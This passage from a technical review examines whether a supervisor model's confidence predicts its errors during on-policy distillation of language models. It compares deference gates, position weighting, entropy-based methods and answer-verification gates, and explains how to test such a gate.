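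Most wrong answers can have high confidence even when high-confidence answers are less likely to be wrong. This happened in Sánchez's audit under the original grader, where 120 wrong answers had high confidence and 47 did not, because the models gave nearly all their answers high confidence. On MBPP+, too, three of the four code models did at least slightly better on their most confident programs than on all their programs. Errors were concentrated among the most confident outputs only for two models on BigCodeBench.

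These comparisons treat all errors alike. To show that overconfidence is concentrated on the important errors, a study would have to measure how much each error harms the learner and check whether confidence is higher on the more harmful ones. None of the five studies described here does this. The two studies of factual questions come closest, because the model could have answered the questions, but neither compares the share of confident errors on questions whose answers the model knew with the share on questions whose answers it didn't know.

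Armandpour and colleagues' method of letting the learner continue from each candidate token could supply the missing measurement of how much each supervisor error harms the learner. For every step the supervisor gets wrong, researchers would record the supervisor's confidence and how far the learner's success rate falls when it adopts the step. A sign error that lowers success from 80% to 5% would then count much more than one that the learner corrects two lines later.

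Until such measurements exist, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that confident errors are common among errors of all kinds. That is enough to make them harmful to a model learning from a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor makes 100 equally important errors, giving the wrong token a probability of 0.98 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half, and the learner gives each wrong token 0.3. If the push towards a wrong token is the supervisor's probability minus the learner's, the confident half accounts for 34 of the 44 units of push, or 77%.

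## Using confidence to decide when to follow the supervisor

A deference gate chooses at each step between two models that can both be wrong. The learner should follow the supervisor when

P(supervisor wrong) × cost of the supervisor's error < P(learner wrong) × cost of the learner's error,

where both probabilities refer to that particular step. If the two errors cost the same, the learner should follow whichever model is more likely to be right. If an error copied from the supervisor does twice as much harm, and the learner is wrong 20% of the time, it should follow only where the supervisor is wrong less than 10% of the time. The costs can differ because a confident supervisor pushes its errors strongly into the learner's probabilities.

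### Why one model's confidence is not enough

The supervisor's confidence estimates the chance that the supervisor is right, but not the chance that the learner is. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated. On an algebra step, the supervisor has an 85% chance of being right and the learner 95%. On a geometry step, the supervisor has a 60% chance and the learner 20%. The learner should keep its own algebra step and follow the supervisor on the geometry step, for an average of 1.55 correct steps out of two. No threshold on the supervisor's confidence gives that result, because any threshold low enough to accept the geometry step also accepts the algebra step. The best threshold accepts both, for an average of 1.45.

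In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study cascades, in which a first classifier either answers or hands the input to a second one. In a deference gate, the supervisor corresponds to the first model and the learner to the second. The best rule is to hand over when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for using the second model. A threshold on the first model's confidence can match this rule if sorting the inputs by that confidence gives the same order as sorting them by the gap between the two models' chances of being right. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally accurate on every input.

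They found that a simple confidence threshold often works well, but that a rule trained to predict the gap does better when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are noisy, or when the data change after training. The first case is likely in distillation, because a learner is usually better at some kinds of problem than others. Noisy labels resemble steps that are hard for both models, where the supervisor's confidence is low but the learner would do no better. However, they studied classifiers that choose a label, not models that write reasoning steps.

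A gate can also use the learner's confidence. On-policy distillation already computes both models' probabilities for every token the learner writes, so this score takes almost no extra compute. But the learner's confidence must also predict the learner's own errors, and it needs the same tests as the supervisor's.

### What a gate gains and loses

Suppose again that the supervisor gets 100 of 1,000 steps wrong. The table compares two gates that each reject 10% of the correct steps but catch different numbers of wrong ones.

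| | Weaker gate | Stronger gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong steps rejected | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong steps rejected | 30 | 70 |
| Right steps rejected | 90 | 90 |
| Steps accepted | 880 | 840 |
| Error rate among accepted steps | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Share of rejected steps that were right | 75% | 56% |

The weaker gate lowers the error rate among accepted steps only from 10% to 8%, and three quarters of the steps it rejects are correct. If the confidence signal had just two values, high and low, its AUROC would be 0.60 for the weaker gate and 0.80 for the stronger one. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56 when steps at the same position were compared. On mathematics steps, the signals with an AUROC near 0.80 have required labelled errors or reference answers.

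A gate can lower the error rate among accepted steps without helping overall, because the learner still has to act on the rejected steps. If the learner makes its own move on those steps and is right 80% of the time, the total number of correct steps rises from 900 to 906 with the weaker gate and to 938 with the stronger one. If it is right only 70% of the time on these steps, which are probably harder than average, the totals are 894 and 922. The weaker gate then does harm, even though the error rate among its accepted steps hasn't changed. To break even, the learner must be right on the rejected steps as often as the supervisor was. The last row of the table gives this rate for each gate.

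Some gates skip the update on a rejected step instead of using the learner's move. With the weaker gate, this would make the learner miss 90 correct steps to avoid 30 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong step does and how easily the learner can learn the same thing from other training data.

### The branch test

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a distillation supervisor's uncertainty shows where its guidance is unreliable. They studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the supervisor and the learner are the same model, here Qwen3-4B. Only the supervisor's prompt includes the correct final answer. They drew 84 problems from MATH and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition.

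The test has four stages.

1. The learner solves each problem. Only solutions that reach the right answer stay in the test, which left 61 usable problems.
2. The supervisor reads each solution, and the researchers choose up to five positions where it spreads its probability over several tokens.
3. At each position, they insert each of the supervisor's three most likely tokens in turn and let the learner finish the solution six times.
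4. They call the position unreliable if all three tokens lead to the right answer in fewer than 40% of attempts. They call it harmless if at least two of the tokens succeed in at least 75% of attempts, and leave out everything in between.

The learner writes the endings because the supervisor has seen the answer and could recover from almost any token. The test therefore measures whether the supervisor's suggestions help a model that doesn't know the answer.

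Liu and colleagues then checked which scores separated the unreliable positions from the harmless ones. They subtracted each problem's average from every score, so no score could do well just by identifying hard problems.

| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.50–0.84 |
| Disagreement between copies of the supervisor with random parts switched off | 0.51 | 0.50–0.62 |
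| Dirichlet precision, another measure of the spread between those copies | 0.54 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Entropy over the 16 most likely tokens | 0.57 | 0.51–0.72 |
| Early position in the solution | 0.83 | 0.66–0.95 |

None of the four uncertainty scores had an AUROC much better than chance, while position alone did well. Of the 279 labelled positions, 271 were harmless and 8 were unreliable. A gate that blocked all 279 because of their high entropy would have blocked about 34 harmless positions for every unreliable one.

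### How far the branch test goes

With only 8 unreliable positions, the AUROCs are very imprecise. The interval for entropy reaches 0.84, just above the estimate for position, so the data don't rule out that entropy is nearly as good as position.

The test also puts entropy at a disadvantage because it includes only high-entropy positions, so the score varies less between them. Entropy might still distinguish these positions from ones where the supervisor is sure of the next token, but the test includes none of those. It therefore provides no evidence about confident errors, which are the ones a confidence gate lets through.

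The supervisor is also unusual in that it is no larger than the learner, and its only advantage is that it has seen the answer. A stronger model without the answer could be unreliable in different places. Because every solution in the test led to the right answer, the test doesn't show what happens when the supervisor has to continue from a learner's mistake.

Position might predict the labels because it reflects how much of the problem remains, which has little to do with the supervisor. Near the end of a correct solution, the learner will usually finish correctly whichever token comes next. Near the beginning, it has to solve almost the whole problem, and if it can do that only 30% of the time, even a good token will look unreliable. Letting the learner continue from its own token at the same position would show how much of the effect comes from the remaining work, but the published protocol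 doesn't include this comparison.

The early errors in ProcessBench and in Zhu and colleagues' study suggest that early steps are risky, but the models that wrote the solutions made those errors. A gate has to identify where the supervisor's guidance goes wrong.

### Weighting by position

Liu and colleagues used the result to design a training weight that rises through the solution:

weight = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ((r − 0.3) / 0.1),

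where r runs from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.29 at the start, 0.96 at r = 0.6 and almost 1 at the end. The learner still receives guidance on every token, but early tokens count for less.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B, averaged over 12 answers per problem and three rounds of evaluation. HMMT is another high-school competition.

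| Problem set | Equal weights | Weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| Average | 70.3 | 70.7 |

The average gain was 0.39 points. With the same weights, it was 0.35 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.50 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. These gains are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of one point is about 11 more correct answers out of 1,080. The three rounds vary only the evaluation, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training.

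The AIME problems and some of the MATH problems also appeared in the branch test that suggested the weights. HMMT is the only set with no problems in that test. Its score fell by 0.6 points, but rose by 1.5 points with a schedule that discounts early tokens more heavily. All four schedules that Liu and colleagues tried raised the average across the four sets by 0.30 to 0.65 points, so the exact shape of the weights seems to matter little.

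In addition to position weighting, the new method averages the loss within each solution before averaging across solutions, so that long solutions no longer count for more than short ones. Liu and colleagues saw the full gain on AIME 2024 only when they combined the two changes.

### Methods that use the supervisor's entropy

Two recent training methods based on entropy reportedly help, although such methods should not help much if entropy is a poor predictor of reliability. The two methods use entropy in opposite ways.

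Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, add a training penalty where the supervisor is uncertain. In ordinary on-policy distillation, a learner can settle on one of the supervisor's preferred tokens and drop the others. Where the supervisor's entropy exceeds 0.8, the penalty discourages the learner from giving too little probability to any of the supervisor's likely tokens.

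The supervisor was Qwen3-8B, and the learners were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Across six sets of mathematics problems, their average accuracy was 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts was 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points higher.

*When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces guidance where the supervisor is uncertain, as a deference gate would. The learner writes eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic check marks the final answers. Standard reinforcement learning from such marks gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame. The new method shifts credit and blame between tokens according to how the supervisor's probability for each token compares with the learner's. It multiplies each shift by exp(−H/τ), where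 H is the supervisor's entropy and τ is a constant, so the supervisor has little influence where it is uncertain.

They tested the entropy factor with a 1.7-billion-parameter learner and a 4-billion-parameter supervisor on three sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 20.3% without shifting credit, 21.1% with shifting but no entropy factor, and 25.6% with both, so most of the improvement came with the entropy factor. These appear to be single training runs, and they note that the rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate still needs confirmation. The complete system beat the best competing method by 0.9 points with this learner and by 0.6 with a 4-billion-parameter one, averaged over five problem sets.

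### Avoiding errors or steadying the training

Jin and colleagues give more guidance at uncertain positions, while Zhang and colleagues give less. If high entropy mainly marked the supervisor's mistakes, giving more guidance there should do harm. The gains from doing so are easier to explain by diversity and stability, as Jin and colleagues do.

They found that after ordinary distillation, only 6.8% of the learner's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% of the supervisor's, so the learner had lost many of the supervisor's alternatives. In a small simulation with 80 possible tokens, the learner's preferred token changed about 84 times during training when the supervisor was uncertain and about 7 times when the supervisor was confident. For the two larger learners, the gain was also greater in the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts than in average accuracy,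 as one would expect from more varied solutions.

The location of the extra penalty seems to matter. For the 1.7-billion-parameter learner, average accuracy on four of the problem sets was 31.7% with the penalty at high-entropy positions, 30.2% with it everywhere and 29.4% with it at random positions. Ordinary distillation reached 30.4%. Rewarding the learner for high entropy in general kept its solutions about as varied but gave only 30.2%, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Copying the supervisor's particular alternatives helped, which suggests that many were sound.

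The benefit may not carry over to other settings. When Liu and colleagues reran the method in self-distillation, it scored 1.1 points below equal weighting on average.

Stability is again a plausible explanation for the results of Zhang and colleagues' method. At the start of training, 82% of the largest tenth of disagreements between supervisor and learner occurred in the quarter of positions where the supervisor's entropy was highest. The entropy factor reduced these disagreements by 37% on average. Shrinking the largest adjustments can steady training whether or not the supervisor was wrong at those positions.

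Zhang and colleagues also checked their method against steps that Claude Opus 4.8 had labelled valid or invalid in the learner's failed solutions. The method placed slightly more blame on the invalid steps, with a difference of 0.0048 in weights that average 1. Shuffling the entropy values within each solution halved the difference to 0.0024, so entropy carried some information about where the errors were, but the effect was tiny. The labels cover only the learner's errors, so they can't show whether the method avoids the supervisor's.

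They also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem at 19 points during ordinary on-policy distillation. The supervisor favoured the wrong solution, relative to the learner, in 39% to 51% of pairs, so this relative preference ranked whole solutions only slightly better than chance. It measures preference rather than confidence, but it is the signal that on-policy distillation trains on.

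Researchers could separate the two explanations by labeling the supervisor's guidance as right or wrong at a sample of positions, then applying the entropy rule only where the guidance was right. If the learner improved just as much, avoiding supervisor errors could not be the cause.

### Checking the supervisor's answers instead

A gate can test whether the supervisor can solve the problem instead of using confidence. In *Verify Before You Distill*, the AllSpark Team has the supervisor write three solutions to each training problem and checks the final answers automatically. If at least two are right, the learner trains on the supervisor's guidance for that problem. Otherwise, it learns from automatic checks of its own four attempts instead.

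The team chose this design after finding that the supervisor's confidence barely predicted its reliability on code. The team also reports that, on problems where the supervisor was usually wrong, the most confident of its ten answers was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. A randomly chosen answer to such problems is also wrong more than half the time, so these figures are less striking than they look.

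The learners were Qwen models with 4 and 35 billion parameters, and each supervisor was the same model after reinforcement learning in mathematics, code or instruction following. Across seven tests, the smaller learner averaged 54.6 with ordinary on-policy distillation and 56.7 with the gate, while the larger one averaged 62.4 and 63.5. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ordinary distillation raised the larger learner's score only from 60.0 to 60.2, while the gated version raised it to 64.0, above its supervisor's 62.7.

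Some of the gain comes from the learner's graded attempts rather than from rejecting the supervisor. To separate the two effects, the team ran a version that skips the problems where the supervisor fails.

| Training | No gate | Skip rejected problems | Learn from own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| Mathematics, 35B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| All three domains, 4B | 53.4 | 55.0 | 54.5 |
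| All three domains, 35B | 61.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 |

Rejecting the supervisor helped in all four cases, though by less than 0.1 points for the larger learner in mathematics. This is better evidence about avoiding bad guidance than the entropy methods provide, because the gate acts on checked answers and the skipping version adds no other source of learning. However, the study didn't test a gate based on the supervisor's confidence on whole problems, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit such a gate would have achieved.

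A gate that is too strict can lower the learner's score. In a separate test with five supervisor solutions per problem, the smaller learner did best when the gate required three correct answers. When the gate required all five to be correct, it rejected too much useful guidance, and the learner's score on HMMT fell to 52.0, below the 54.3 from ordinary distillation.

Three solutions also give only a rough estimate of how often the supervisor solves a problem. A supervisor that solves it 80% of the time will fail the two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time, and one that solves it 30% of the time will pass about 22% of the time. The learner will therefore lose some good guidance and receive some bad guidance even when every check is accurate.

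The extra computation added little training time in this setup because the supervisor's processors were mostly idle while the learner wrote its solutions. Average use of those processors rose from 10% to 79% in one run with the smaller learner. In a matched run with the larger learner on code, each training step took 5.9% longer. Someone who pays for the supervisor's output by the token would pay in full for three more solutions per problem.

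The gate's larger drawback is that it needs an automatic check, which excludes most proofs, plans and open-ended writing. It also accepts or rejects whole problems, so once a problem passes, the learner follows the supervisor at every token, even where the supervisor's guidance on the learner's half-finished attempt is wrong.

### Testing a gate before relying on it

Someone who still wants to use confidence to decide whether to follow individual steps should start with a sample from the domain where the learner will train. In on-policy distillation, the supervisor and the learner should each write a next step from the same points in the learner's unfinished attempts, because the decision rule compares the two models. Labellers then mark both steps without seeing any confidence scores. If a tenth of the supervisor's steps are wrong, 1,000 of them will include about 100 errors, enough to measure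 an AUROC near 0.7 to within about 0.06. The estimate will be less precise if many errors come from the same problems. If labellers often disagree, the labels are not yet good enough to test whether confidence predicts errors.

The next stage is to measure how well confidence ranks steps at the same position. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for this comparison. When a supervisor and a learner each continued from the same point in the learner's text, the supervisor's entropy fell steadily along its own continuation but not along the learner's. A supervisor can therefore become more confident simply by reading more of its own writing, and this measurement doesn't involve correctness. If the AUROC falls to near 0.5 within each position, a weight based on position would work as well as one based on confidence.

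The threshold should be chosen on one set of problems and tested on another. The gain from each candidate threshold is the number of rejected steps that the learner got right minus the number that the supervisor got right. A threshold has failed if its gain disappears on the second set. If the learner is right on 80% of rejected steps, the weaker gate in the table gains 6 correct steps per 1,000, with a margin of error of about 13 either way, and the stronger gate gains 38, with a margin of about 16. Both margins assume that the models' errors are independent. A sample of 1,000 steps could therefore confirm the stronger gate's gain but not the weaker one's.

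A short training run should then compare the confidence gate with one that rejects the same number of steps at random. If the learner does equally well with random rejection, the confidence signal adds nothing, and any improvement over ordinary distillation comes from using less guidance.

During training, someone should keep checking accepted steps as well as rejected ones, because the gate is working only if the error rate among accepted steps is lower than it was without the gate. Auditing only the weaker gate's rejected steps would miss the 70 errors it accepted, including all those the supervisor made with high confidence, even though a quarter of the rejected steps were wrong, compared with 10% of steps originally. Random samples of accepted steps reveal these errors, but the samples have to be large. It takes about 700 accepted steps to measure an error rate of 8% to within two percentage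 points, which is just enough to distinguish it from the original 10%.

These measurements apply only to the models and problems that produced them. The AllSpark Team's comparison of mathematics and code shows how much results can differ between domains. A new version of the supervisor may also assign higher probabilities to everything it writes, so that more steps pass an unchanged threshold. A sudden rise in the share of accepted steps is an early warning that is easy to monitor, and labeling a fresh sample will show whether the newly accepted steps are correct.

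The learner also changes, even when the supervisor and the problems stay the same. A confidence threshold of 80% makes sense while the learner is right on 80% of steps. If its accuracy rises to 92%, the learner will follow the supervisor on many steps where it would do better alone. Testing the learner without help on a sample of the steps that pass the threshold can detect this. If the learner is more accurate than the supervisor on the steps that only just pass, the threshold is too low.
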